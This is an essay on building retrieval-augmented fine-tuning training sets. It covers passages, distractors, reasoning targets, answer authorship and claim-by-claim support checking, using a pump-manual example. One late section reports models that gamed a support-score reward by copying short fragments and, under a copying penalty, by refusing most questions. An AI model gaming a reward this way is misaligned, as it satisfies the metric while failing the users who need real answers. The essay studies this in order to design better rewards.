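A model that receives several search results at once needs training to find the right one. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024), short for retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, describes a training set for this purpose, and much later work either adopts its method or compares against it. Each example gives the model a question and several passages, usually including the gold one. The model learns to write a few sentences of reasoning that quote the gold passage, followed by the answer.

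### From manuals to passages, questions and answers

The first step is to split the documents into passages short enough for a search system to index and for several to fit in one prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) suggests about 128 tokens for question answering and 512 for summarising, but concludes that no size suits every system. A splitter can cut at a fixed length, at the ends of sentences or between sections. In a pump manual, a fixed-length cut can separate a torque table from the heading that names the pump, and a model can't use "tighten the flange bolts to 42 Nm" if nothing identifies the pump. Copying the manual's title and section heading onto every passage is an easy way to prevent this.

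Whole sections are not always the better unit, though. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on exams for nuclear reactor operators, with passages from engineering handbooks in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, the model did better with whole sections than with overlapping windows of 1,000 characters (64.6% against 62.3%). After fine-tuning, the windows did better (79.8% against 77.6%). These differences are small, but they are a reason to choose the splitter by testing the fine-tuned model.

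The pump maker already has its engineers' questions. Teams that have none usually get a language model to write some from each passage. LlamaIndex's *raft dataset*, a generator for RAFT training sets, prompts the model for five per passage by default, while *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a set with one per passage. Generated questions need checking, because many make sense only next to their passage. In *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*, Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025) had a model write questions about two IBM technical books and told it not to refer to the text. They still had to remove 17% of the test questions for one book and 28% for the other because they contained phrases like "in the above passage".

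A generated question comes with its gold passage, since the model wrote it from that passage. For an engineer's question, someone has to find the page and confirm that it supports every claim in the answer.

The next step is to add distractors. A user replying to cemremengu's *Distractor document chunk size*, a thread in the RAFT code repository, quotes code that draws them at random from all the other passages. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, instead took them from their own search system's results, so that the model would be trained on the search errors it would encounter in use. With either method, a distractor must not contain the answer. For example, if the maintenance schedule at the back of the Varda 210 manual repeats the 42 Nm figure, it is a second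 gold passage.

The last thing to add is the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question, the passages and the verified answer, and asked for an explanation that leads to that answer, with special markers around every verbatim quotation. In one of their examples, the question is which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office in. The reasoning quotes one passage to show that the family is involved in The Oberoi Group and another to show that the group's head office is in Delhi, then answers "Delhi". For the pump maker, the engineer's 42 Nm would stay as the answer, and the language model would write only the explanation of how the page leads to that figure.

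### The pump question as a finished example

With four distractors, as in RAFT's main experiments, the pump demonstration could look like this:

| Part | Text | Counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer from the passages. Quote the words you rely on, then give the answer. | No |
| Passage 1 | Varda 310, assembly. Tighten the flange bolts crosswise, first to 18 Nm, then to 38 Nm. | No |
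| Passage 2 | Varda 210, storage. Drain the casing if the room may fall below 0 °C. | No |
| Passage 3 (gold) | Varda 210, assembly. Tighten the flange bolts crosswise, first to 20 Nm, then to 42 Nm. | No |
| Passage 4 | Varda 150, wiring. Connect the earth lead before the supply. | No |
| Passage 5 | Varda 210, noise. A rattle at the intake usually means trapped air. | No |
| Question | What torque do the flange bolts of the Varda 210 take? | No |
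| Target: reasoning | The assembly page for the Varda 210 has the instruction "Tighten the flange bolts crosswise, first to 20 Nm, then to 42 Nm." The first figure is an intermediate step, so the final torque is 42 Nm. | Yes |
| Target: answer | 42 Nm | Yes |

The word "gold" is a label for the reader and does not appear in the prompt. The passages are in random order. The code in the repository thread puts the gold passage first and the distractors after it, so without a later shuffle the model could lower its loss by always answering from passage 1.

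Training software restricts the loss to the target by giving every prompt token a label that the loss function skips. Decoding a few examples is a good way to check that this works. With five 300-token passages and a 60-token target, a mistake would mean that about 96% of the training tokens teach the model to reproduce manuals. Lee and colleagues' results show how harmful that can be.

The quotation changes which tokens the model has to learn. The target already contains "42 Nm" twice before the final answer, so the model can predict the figure there almost with certainty, and it adds very little to the loss. Most words inside the quotation are also easy to predict once the model has started copying. The hard token is probably the "20", because that is where the instructions for the Varda 210 and the Varda 310 first differ. If so, most of the training signal comes from choosing the right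 page, which is the skill the pump maker wants. This follows from the form of the loss, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure it.

Verbatim quotation also makes the training set easy to check. A script can search the prompt for each quotation and reject any example in which it finds no match.

### Examples with and without the gold passage

RAFT writes $Q$ for the question, $D^*$ for the gold passage, $D_i$ for a distractor and $A^*$ for the reasoned answer. A share $P$ of the examples include the gold passage and the rest have only distractors. With $k$ passages in every prompt, the two kinds are

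$$
\begin{aligned}
P:&\quad Q + D^* + D_1 + \dots + D_{k-1} \;\to\; A^* \\
1-P:&\quad Q + D_1 + \dots + D_k \;\to\; A^*
\end{aligned}
$$

At $P = 0.8$ and $k = 5$, a set of 1,000 questions would have 800 prompts with a gold passage and four distractors, and 200 prompts with five distractors. If the total varied between the two groups, the model could learn to predict from the number of passages whether the answer was among them.

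Both lines have the same target. Zhang and colleagues intend the second kind, without the gold passage, to make the model memorise some answers instead of reading them. For an unpublished torque, that amounts to closed-book training with irrelevant text in the prompt. If the target still quotes the assembly page, the example also trains the model to quote a page it can't see. Deußer and colleagues told the model that wrote their targets to use only the supplied passages and to say when these didn't answer the question, so their examples without a gold passage should mostly teach refusal. Whether a training set should contain such examples at all is a separate question.

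### What RAFT gained, and over what

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B and tested it on five datasets. One was HotpotQA, and another was PubMed QA, which has yes-or-no questions about medical research. The other three require a working call to a machine-learning model listed in the documentation of HuggingFace, Torch Hub or TensorFlow Hub. All scores are percentages.

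| Model | PubMed QA | HotpotQA | HuggingFace | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, with passages | 71.60 | 41.50 | 29.08 | 60.21 | 65.59 |
| Llama 2, no fine-tuning | 56.50 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2, no fine-tuning, with passages | 58.80 | 0.03 | 26.43 | 8.60 | 43.06 |
| Closed-book fine-tuning | 59.70 | 6.38 | 61.06 | 84.94 | 86.56 |
| Closed-book fine-tuning, tested with passages | 71.60 | 4.41 | 42.59 | 82.80 | 60.29 |
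| RAFT | 73.30 | 35.28 | 74.00 | 84.95 | 86.86 |
| RAFT without the reasoning | 68.30 | 25.62 | 59.07 | 86.56 | 83.21 |

The largest differences in this table are the least informative. On HotpotQA the score rises from 0.03 to 35.28, but Zhang and colleagues attribute the low baseline to answers in the wrong style, so it doesn't show that Llama 2 was unable to read the passages in its prompt.

In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that, before fine-tuning, a chat model with retrieved passages matched the expected HotpotQA answer exactly in 3.3% of cases, though its score for overlapping words was 12.3. Fine-tuning the model with gold passages raised exact matches to 30.7%, and fine-tuning it with passages retrieved for a different question raised them to 31.0%. A model can't learn to read the right passage from examples that contain only wrong ones, so nearly all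 of the rise must have another cause, most likely that the model learned to give short answers in the expected form. Bhushan and colleagues instead used language models to judge whether an answer had the right meaning, and Llama 2 7B with retrieval and no fine-tuning scored between 58% and 73% on questions about the two IBM books.

Closed-book fine-tuning is a fairer baseline because it also teaches the answer format. RAFT beats the better of the two closed-book results by 29 points on HotpotQA, 13 on HuggingFace, 1.7 on PubMed QA and 0.3 on TensorFlow Hub. It has no lead on Torch Hub, where the two scores are 84.94 and 84.95. Every Torch Hub score in the table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 186. If the test has 186 questions, both models got 158 right and their scores differ only because of rounding.

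Even the HotpotQA lead calls for some caution. A closed-book model that scores 4.41 when given the passages is a very weak baseline, considering the results Ding and colleagues got from training on irrelevant passages. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, training with passages raised Llama 2's score by only about six points on average. GPT-3.5, a larger model with no special training, also scored six points higher than RAFT on HotpotQA, although RAFT beat it on the other four datasets.

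In the API results for TensorFlow Hub, the closed-book model scored 86.56% without seeing any documentation, and giving it passages lowered the score to 60.29%. The model could score well without passages because the training and test questions draw on the same documents. Zhang and colleagues chose this setting deliberately and compare it to studying for an open-book exam. It suits a technician who asks about a manual that was in the training set, but the results don't show how well the model would answer questions about the manual for a new pump.

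#### How many gold passages and distractors

To choose $P$, Zhang and colleagues varied it on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Each test prompt contained the gold passage and four distractors. The best value was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the dataset, even though the answer was always in the prompt. They single out 80% as helpful, but it was not the best value for any of the three datasets.

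Bhushan and colleagues tuned the same setting on their two books and also settled on including the gold passage in only 40% of the examples. (Their lower-case $p$ is the share *without* it, so they report the optimum as 0.6.) In both studies the test questions came from the training documents, where memorised answers can help. I would not use a value as low as 40% for documents the model hasn't trained on.

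The best number of distractors also varied by dataset. Models did best when trained on prompts with the gold passage plus three distractors for Natural Questions, two for TriviaQA and one for HotpotQA. Training on the gold passage alone generally did worse, and models trained with distractors were more robust to changes in the number of passages at test time. Zhang and colleagues used four distractors in their main experiments, more than was best for any of these datasets.

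#### How much the reasoning contributes

Adding the reasoning to the target raised HotpotQA from 25.62 to 35.28 and HuggingFace from 59.07 to 74.00, with smaller gains on PubMed QA and TensorFlow Hub. Torch Hub fell from 86.56 to 84.95, which would be three questions out of 186. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced overfitting, because when the target is a bare answer, the loss drops quickly and the model fits short answers too closely.

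The ablation also weakens the case for putting passages in the training prompts. Without the reasoning, RAFT scores below the better closed-book result on PubMed QA, HuggingFace and TensorFlow Hub, so its lead on those three datasets depends on the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the closed-book model also trained on reasoned answers. The only output they print from it is a bare film title, which suggests that it didn't, at least on HotpotQA. A clean comparison would train both models on the same reasoned answers and vary only the passages.

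### The recipe on newer models

Hwang and colleagues compared training with and without retrieved passages. They trained copies of Gemma 4 31B on the same 3,577 exam questions, with the same reasoned answers written by Gemini 3 Flash. One copy trained on the question alone, while the RAFT copies also had four retrieved passages in each prompt. All of them received passages in the test. The copy trained without passages scored higher than the RAFT copies, by 2.3 points with one way of splitting the handbooks and by 2.2 with the other.

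The table compares this result with three other later tests. *TriageRAG* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on questions the model had generated, with gold passages in 80% of the prompts and no reasoning in the targets. Every model in the table was given passages at test time. The figures for Bhushan and colleagues come from one of their two judge models, and the figure for Deußer and colleagues is a composite score out of 100.

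| Test | Model | No fine-tuning | Closed-book fine-tuning | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhushan and colleagues, book 1 | Mistral 7B | 79.3 | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| Bhushan and colleagues, book 2 | Mistral 7B | 67.5 | 66.3 | 77.2 |
| Hwang and colleagues, windows | Gemma 4 31B | 62.3 | 79.8 | 77.5 |
| Hwang and colleagues, sections | Gemma 4 31B | 64.6 | 77.6 | 75.5 |
| Varshney and Yadav, medicine | Qwen3 4B | 61.7 | not tested | 64.1 |
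| Varshney and Yadav, computer science | Qwen3 4B | 63.6 | not tested | 67.3 |
| Deußer and colleagues, financial rules | Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.8 | not tested | 72.5 |

RAFT beats the model without fine-tuning in every row, but its advantage over closed-book fine-tuning is inconsistent.

The deficit on the reactor exams may come from the way Hwang and colleagues assembled their examples. Gemini wrote its reasoning from passages found by one search method, while the training prompts contained passages found by another. A target answer could therefore contain facts missing from its own prompt. This is their leading explanation, although they have not measured how often it happened. Some answers may also have been cut off, because the training software accepted 2,048 tokens per example and the passages alone could run to 7,000 characters, or roughly 1,750 tokens. The deficit is also only 16 questions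 out of 697 with the first splitter. I read this more as a warning to write each answer from the passages that will appear in its prompt than as a refutation of RAFT.

The gains on the IBM books have a different weakness, because the RAFT model's overall lead on book 1 came entirely from questions where the search had failed. It got about 77% of these right, against 59% for Mistral without fine-tuning. It could answer them from memory because the training questions and answers covered 84% of the book's text. When the search returned something from the right chapter, the RAFT model got about 87% right and Mistral without fine-tuning about 94%. On book 2, the RAFT model was ahead in both situations. Fine-tuning with RAFT also lowered the model's average on general benchmarks by about five points.

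Bhushan and colleagues improved on this by training on about five differently worded answers to each question and mixing in general prompts paired with the model's own earlier responses. Accuracy on book 1 rose to about 94%, and the drop in general benchmark scores shrank to about one point. Without the varied answers, accuracy fell back to about 85%, so they account for most of the improvement. For the pump maker, this would mean several phrasings of the answer to each torque question, each with a separately drawn set of passages.

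Varshney and Yadav tested whether a planned mixture of gold passages and distractors works better than ordinary search results. They trained another copy of the model on the same number of randomly chosen questions, each with whatever five passages the search returned. It scored 64.2% in medicine and 67.6% in computer science, about the same as the RAFT-style copy. In medicine, the model had already reached 64.0% after general training in using passages, before either set was added. In computer science, the original model did slightly better without passages (68.0%) than the RAFT-style copy did with them. However, the target answers contained no reasoning, so the test omits the component that contributed most in the original ablation.

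Newer models also have less to gain from this kind of training. Ding and colleagues found that, across four question-answering datasets, Llama 2 7B matched the reference answer exactly in 2% of cases before fine-tuning, and Llama 3 8B did so in 35%. The gap between their best and worst training methods shrank from about 11 points with the older model to 8 with the newer one. A gain as large as RAFT's on HotpotQA would be hard to repeat on a model that already answers in roughly the right form.

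The financial-rules test is the closest to the pump maker's case, because it used documents the model had not seen in training. The standard split of their dataset let the same rulebooks appear in both training and test questions, so Deußer and colleagues divided the 40 documents again, putting each in either the training set or the test set. They trained on just 150 to 200 examples, 70% of them with a gold passage. All three models they managed to adapt improved, and Gemma 2 2B, the smallest, improved most.

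Their score is a poor measure of how well a model uses the passages, though. It averages how well the passages support the answer, how rarely they contradict it, and what share of their obligations the answer covers. Qwen scored 65.7 without passages and 66.8 with them. Coverage alone shows a larger difference, rising from 17% without passages to 30% with them and 41% after RAFT. Some of that last increase may reflect longer answers, since the training targets listed every obligation in the passages. Without training, Qwen matched RAFT's overall score of 72.5 when given three worked examples in the prompt.

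Deußer and colleagues could not adapt two other models. For Gemma 3 12B, the loss barely moved during training, and they suspect that the model could already recover the target from its input. The gradient argument predicts such a flat loss when a passage makes its answer nearly certain, but a fault in the training setup could also cause it.

The adapted models then answered questions about Australian court cases without further training. Qwen's score fell from 64.2 to 58.1 and Gemma 2's from 47.7 to 45.3, while Teuken's rose from 55.9 to 58.6. Qwen and Gemma had learned to write the short answers that suit a numbered rulebook, and these left out most of what a long judgment contains. A company whose documents range from torque tables to long fault reports should therefore include examples of each in its training set.

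## Choosing who writes the answers

No language model could have supplied the engineer's "42 Nm", but someone still has to write the rest of the target, including the explanation and the sentences a technician will read. The engineer can write it, or a stronger model can write it from the page and the engineer's figure, as GPT-4 did for RAFT. The model about to be trained can also write it. Training on its own wording should change the model less, because it already assigns that wording a high probability, but it makes the most mistakes of the three.

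Many training sets contain answers that the passages in their prompts don't support, because the answers existed first and the passages came later.

### Attaching passages to existing answers

Expert answers are expensive and public collections of questions and answers are free, so the usual shortcut is to run each public question through a search system and paste the results into the prompt. *RA-DIT* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with 20 public datasets covering dialogue, question answering, reading comprehension, summarising and step-by-step reasoning. Its search index held 399 million chunks of Wikipedia and web text, each at most 200 words.

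For every question, Lin, Chen and colleagues retrieved the best-matching chunks and made a separate training example from each one. Each example had one chunk under the label "Background", and all the examples for a question had the same answer. They computed the loss only on the answer tokens. For summarising tasks, and for reading questions that make no sense without their text, they used the original text instead of retrieved chunks. In a second step, they trained the search system to favour chunks that made the correct answer more probable.

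Together, the two steps raised the average score of Meta's LLaMA 65B over ten test sets from 43.1 to 50.5, and from 52.7 to 55.2 with five worked examples in the prompt. The researchers also trained a copy on the same datasets without retrieval to find out what the attached passages contributed. The next table gives averages over six development sets, using the original search system and ten retrieved chunks per question.

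| LLaMA 65B | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 44.3 | 56.6 |
| Fine-tuned without retrieved passages | 47.8 | 55.6 |
| Fine-tuned with retrieved passages | 51.0 | 55.8 |

The attached passages added 3.2 points in the first column and 0.2 in the second, where the untrained model scored highest. The model could probably learn most of what it gains from this training from five examples in the prompt.

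The shortcut is riskier for expert data because every chunk gets the same answer, even the wrong ones. Lin, Chen and colleagues did this deliberately so that the model would learn to ignore a misleading chunk and fall back on its memory, which is sensible for a large model and questions about public facts. For the Varda 210, the three chunks might be its assembly page, the assembly page of the Varda 310 and some storage advice, and all three prompts would have "42 Nm" as their target. Only the first example is grounded, and the other two train the model to disregard the supplied passage.

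Even the right page may support only part of the answer, because a search system looks for text that matches the question, while the person who wrote the answer drew on whatever they knew or had looked up elsewhere. In *Listen to the Context*, Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the answers was supported by the supplied text in the training data of ClimateGPT, a Llama 2 model specialised in climate science. They used GPT-4o to split each target answer into claims and judge whether the text in the prompt supported them.

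| Author of the answer | Source of the text | Examples | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior experts | Supplied with the answer | 74 | 93% |
| Experts | Supplied with the answer | 403 | 52% |
| Non-experts | Part of the task, such as a text to summarise | 1,160 | 90% |
| Non-experts | Picked afterwards by a program | 2,368 | 43% |

Expertise doesn't explain these differences, since non-experts working from a text came close to the senior experts. The 403 answers in the second row scored badly because their writers attached passages only for the crucial claims. In the last row, the writers gave only web addresses, and a program chose the most relevant chunk from those pages.

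ClimateGPT learned to make little use of the passages in its prompt. They supported 30% of its claims, compared with 25% of the claims it made without seeing them. Thulke and colleagues then retrained it without the non-experts' grounded examples, about 4% of the training set, and support rose to 57%. The removed examples seem to have included about a thousand well-supported ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unsupported answers. A second detector, which marks unsupported stretches of text, marked nothing in 34% of the new model's answers, up from 6%. Neither measurement covers how useful the answers were.

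Showing writers the source passage helps only if they limit their answers to what it supports. For *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022), two linguists examined 200 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset in which crowdworkers chatted while viewing a snippet of Wikipedia. In 62% of the replies, they found something that the snippet did not support, most often an opinion or a personal experience. After training on this data, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced unsupported content in 81% of its replies. The instructions to the pump maker's engineers should therefore require a supporting sentence in the supplied pages for every claim, and explain what to do with knowledge that the pages don't support.

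### Letting the model write its own answers

In *Post-training an LLM for RAG?*, Finlayson, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) kept the questions and passages of the RA-DIT training set but replaced the human answers with answers generated by the model they were about to train, Llama 3 Instruct with either 8 or 70 billion parameters. They used the human answers only as references for grading.

1. The model first improves its own instructions. Starting from a handwritten one, it answers a small set of questions, scores its answers from 1 to 5 against the references, criticises them and proposes new instructions. The best instructions survive several rounds. This happens separately for prompts with and without passages.
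2. Using these instructions, the model writes several candidate answers to each training question, some with the passages in view and others from memory. Another instruction tells it to refuse, which produces refusals worded for that particular question.
3. The same model then judges the candidates, with the reference answer in front of it. It chose poorly from long lists, so the candidates meet in a knockout tournament.
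4. If a candidate matches the reference, the winner becomes the target. If none does, a refusal takes its place.

The researchers tried both supervised fine-tuning on the winners and DPO, with a randomly chosen losing candidate as the answer to avoid.

In the pump example, a candidate written using the assembly page would probably give 42 Nm and be chosen, while one written from memory might give 38 Nm and be rejected. If the search returned only storage advice, all candidates would presumably fail and the target would be a refusal. RA-DIT's method would have trained the model to answer that same prompt with 42 Nm, without a source.

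#### What precision and recall mean here

Because the training changes how often a model refuses, Finlayson and colleagues report two measures in addition to plain accuracy:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{attempted}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{false refusals}}$$

A false refusal occurs when a model declines to answer a question whose answer was in the passages. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 18 wrong, and refuses 12, five of them falsely. Its precision is 70/88, or 79.5%, and its recall is 70/75, or 93.3%.

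But the published recall figures can't come from this formula. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the 8B model trained on its own answers got 82.5% of the questions right with a precision of 87.6%, so it refused about 5.8%. The published recall of 89.9% would require false refusals on 9.3% of the questions, which is more than the model refused in total. The appendix defines recall differently, as the share of questions answered correctly among those whose passages contain the answer. That definition is compatible with the numbers, and under it both wrong answers and refusals lower recall.

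#### The results

The scores in the table are averages over nine datasets. A larger Llama model graded the answers, with a different grader for each model size, so the 8B and 70B rows are not directly comparable.

| Model and training | Precision | Recall | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 75.9 | 78.4 | 66.1 |
| 8B, human answers, no retrieved passages | 73.4 | 79.9 | 68.8 |
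| 8B, human answers, passages attached | 79.2 | 80.2 | 70.7 |
| 8B, self-written answers | 80.6 | 82.3 | 71.0 |
| 8B, self-written answers, DPO | 81.1 | 82.4 | 69.8 |
| 70B, before training | 73.8 | 79.4 | 68.2 |
| 70B, human answers, no retrieved passages | 72.9 | 77.3 | 67.8 |
| 70B, human answers, passages attached | 75.2 | 77.5 | 70.0 |
| 70B, self-written answers | 80.1 | 79.2 | 67.9 |
| 70B, self-written answers, DPO | 77.1 | 84.8 | 72.7 |

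Training on self-written answers gave better precision and recall than training on human answers with attached passages at both model sizes, though with ordinary fine-tuning the smaller model's precision rose by only 1.4 points. The number of correct answers did not always rise. With ordinary fine-tuning, the 70B model got fewer questions right than the one trained on human answers. It reached its high precision by refusing 7 percentage points more questions than before training, and the original model could answer 54% of the questions the fine-tuned model refused. With DPO, the 70B model refused slightly less than before training and got the most questions right.

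Precision may overstate how well the models trained on attached passages perform. Asked when the Orleans hotel in Las Vegas was built, the 8B version replied that the Orleans is a hotel in Las Vegas. The judge counted such replies as refusals, which don't lower precision.

The largest differences appeared when the researchers removed the passages at test time. The 8B model's precision was 69.7 before training. It fell to 44.5 after training on human answers with attached passages and to 65.9 after training on self-written answers, but rose to 71.1 with DPO. Training on human answers without retrieved passages lowered precision to 55.1, so more than half of the fall to 44.5 occurs even without retrieval in training. The rest may reflect the reliance on passages that Lee and colleagues observed in their grounded models.

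It is hard to say how much of this depends on who wrote the answers. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that a better instruction set might have left less to gain, and they suspect that its summarising tasks taught the habit of ignoring the question. The comparison also changes both the writer and the writer's access to the retrieved passages. The human writers never saw the passages, while the model used them to write some of its candidates. Human answers written from the same passages would separate the two effects, and the senior experts who worked on ClimateGPT's data showed that people can write such answers well.

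The tournament's judge compares candidates with the reference answer but doesn't check them against the passages, so a correct answer written from memory can win and enter the training set next to passages that don't support it. This should rarely happen with unpublished torque values, but it could happen often with general engineering questions.

In preliminary results, accuracy collapsed on every question-answering task when the researchers used DPO with the human answer as the preferred one and the model's own as the rejected one. FLAME's preference training on retrieval-written biographies went wrong in a similar way. The pump maker therefore shouldn't set its engineers' original wording against the model's in preference pairs.

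### Strong teachers and familiar wording

An engineer might write "42, star pattern, two goes" where a model would more likely write "Tighten the bolts crosswise in two steps, to a final torque of 42 Nm". The facts are the same, but the engineer's unusual wording adds to the loss without teaching the model anything about pumps. *MixSD* (2026) generalises this into the hypothesis that forgetting comes from target tokens to which the original model assigns low probability.

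Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, tested a related idea on maths, coding and logic problems. They collected solutions to the same problems from several models, removed those with wrong final answers, and kept the ones the model being trained gave the highest probability. Llama 3.1 8B trained on this selection scored 2.7 points higher on average than a copy trained only on solutions by Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest teacher in the pool. The difference was 3.6 points for Mistral 7B. Selecting for general quality may matter less. In *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024), a scoring model picked the best of five answers from one teacher, which raised the students' average scores by only 0.2 and 0.7 points over ordinary sampling.

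Neither study used documents, and selecting answers by probability could easily go wrong when answers must draw on them. "Tighten the bolts to the maker's specification" is probably more likely than any sentence that contains 42 Nm, so selecting by probability alone would lose the figure. It is safer to discard wrong and unsupported candidates first, then compare the probabilities of the rest, computed with the passages in the prompt.

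A compromise is for the expert to supply the content and the model to supply the wording. *iSDFT* (2026) traces this idea to Yang and colleagues, who in 2024 had a model rewrite each reference answer in its own style and then trained it on the rewrites. They called this self-distillation fine-tuning, which is different from the extra loss term that Kaplan and colleagues used. *RAFT: Data Refinement and Adaptive Distillation* (2026) adds a filter to remove rewrites that change the original meaning. It shares only its name with the RAFT of Zhang, Patil and colleagues.

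The pump maker would do well to have an engineer approve the facts, the model being fine-tuned write the answer with the page in its context, and a stronger model check it. Because the stronger model only checks answers, it adds neither its wording nor facts it memorized in training to the targets.

Rejected candidates can also be useful. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on both faithful and unfaithful answers, each type beginning with its own special marker. They produced the unfaithful answers by switching off 100 attention heads that copy information from the prompt. When the model then answered under the faithful marker, the documents supported 80.0% of its statements, compared with 73.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the faithful answers alone. Using unfaithful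 answers made by swapping names in correct ones gave only 73.4%, so the errors apparently have to resemble those that models actually make. On one of the five test sets, however, the share of reference claims that the answers covered fell from 47.9% to 43.1%.

### Checking the pump answer claim by claim

Suppose the engineer has written a fuller answer: "Tighten the flange bolts crosswise to 42 Nm, in two steps. Check them again after 50 hours, because the gasket settles. The 310 takes the same torque." The prompt contains the assembly pages of both pumps.

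The first step is to split the answer into claims that make sense on their own. For example, "Check them again" becomes "The flange bolts of the Varda 210 need checking again after 50 hours". Next, the checker copies out the sentences that bear on each claim, which are much easier to review than a bare yes or no. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), annotators could select up to three sentences per claim, which was enough in the vast majority of cases.

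Each claim then needs a verdict. *Peerify* (2026) uses four: supported, partially supported, not supported and not determined. "Not determined" covers claims that rest on outside knowledge, which keeps claims based on an engineer's experience separate from mistakes.

| Claim | Sentence in the prompt | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final torque for the Varda 210 is 42 Nm | "first to 20 Nm, then to 42 Nm" | Supported | Keep |
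| The bolts need tightening crosswise | "Tighten the flange bolts crosswise" | Supported | Keep |
| The tightening takes two steps | "first to 20 Nm, then to 42 Nm" | Supported, by inference | Keep |
| The bolts need checking again after 50 hours | None | Not determined | Find a passage or delete |
| The gasket settles | None | Not determined | Find a passage or delete |
| The Varda 310 takes the same torque | Varda 310: "first to 18 Nm, then to 38 Nm" | Not supported | Delete and tell the engineer |

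If no other passage is found, the repaired target is "Tighten the flange bolts crosswise, first to 20 Nm, then to 42 Nm." It needs a second check, because a rewrite can introduce new claims. The check also has to use the full text of the passages that will be in the final prompt. The scoring script for *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) originally cut every passage to its first 1,500 characters. With the full passages, 57 of 132 verdicts for one system changed, and its share of supported claims rose from 18.9% to 53.8%.

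Automatic checkers also misjudge complete passages. When Thulke and colleagues tested theirs on Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims paired with evidence, it rejected 99.7% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 20.6% of the supported ones. For example, given a sentence about many species, particularly in the Arctic, it found no support for a claim that warming threatens polar bears. The low support figures for ClimateGPT's training answers may therefore be partly due to checker error. On a different dataset, the same method made the opposite error, accepting most answers that experts had marked as unfaithful, although those labels were noisy. An engineer should look at rejected claims before anyone deletes them, and a sample of accepted ones is worth checking too.

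#### When a high support score is a bad sign

Once a team has a support score, it will be tempted to maximise it. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show where that can lead. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning, using the share of supported sentences as the reward. On the test set ASQA:

| Training | Sentences supported | Words copied from passages | Words per answer | Refusals | Exact match |
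|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Reward for support | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| The same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO, better-supported answer preferred | 94.6% | 53.4% | 55.7 | 1.7% | 41.8 |

The first reward led models to copy short fragments, and penalising the copying led them to refuse to answer. Pham and colleagues got better results by rewarding a sentence only if the passages support it, the model did not copy it, and it adds information that the question does not already contain. "The song was released" fails the last condition when the question is about a song. Across four models and five test sets, this cut the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%.

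Filtering a training set is a weaker form of optimisation than reinforcement learning, but a filter that ranks candidate answers only by how well the documents support them will also favour short and copied answers. Copying is fine for a torque figure, because a technician needs the exact words, but it works less well for explaining why a pump rattles, because the answer may have to combine several pages. Each repaired target should still answer the question, and a reviewer can check this separately from support.

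### When the engineer knows more than the manual

Deleting the 50-hour check makes the example safer to train on but makes the answer worse. Advice like this may be the main reason to ask an engineer. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) measured a similar loss in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*. They took human-written answers, deleted the claims that Llama 3.1 8B was least certain of, and trained the model on the rest. Its answers became more truthful, but a GPT-4o judge instructed to disregard truth found them less helpful. They chose which claims to delete by the model's uncertainty, not by checking them against a document, so deleting claims that a document doesn't support could reduce helpfulness by more or less than this.

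The engineer's conclusion that 20 Nm is only an intermediate step may look like outside knowledge, but it follows from the page, so it can stay in the target answer along with the reasoning. The fact that gaskets settle is general knowledge, and it can stay too if the base model already knows it. The 50-hour interval is different because it is specific to this pump and nobody has written it down.

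The best remedy is for the engineer to write the advice down in a short service note, with a name and a date, saying that the flange bolts of the Varda 210 need checking after 50 hours of running. The company adds the note to the demonstration's prompt and to its own search index. The advice is then grounded, technicians can see where it comes from, and if the interval changes, someone can edit the note without retraining the model. Thulke and colleagues suggest a related repair, searching for a passage to support each unsupported claim and having a language model write one if the search fails. An invented passage can help train a model to read documents, but it should not go into the search index until an engineer has confirmed it.

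If nobody has time to write notes, the target answer could mark the advice as coming from outside the manual. Wu, Ni and colleagues developed a similar method, UNIT, which leaves the human answer unchanged and appends a list of the claims the model is uncertain about. The main answers did not become significantly less helpful or truthful. But the lists were poor at identifying false claims, with a balanced accuracy between 50% and 55%, where chance is 50%. Marking what is absent from the manual should be easier, since the model can compare a claim with the supplied page, but the UNIT experiments did not test this.

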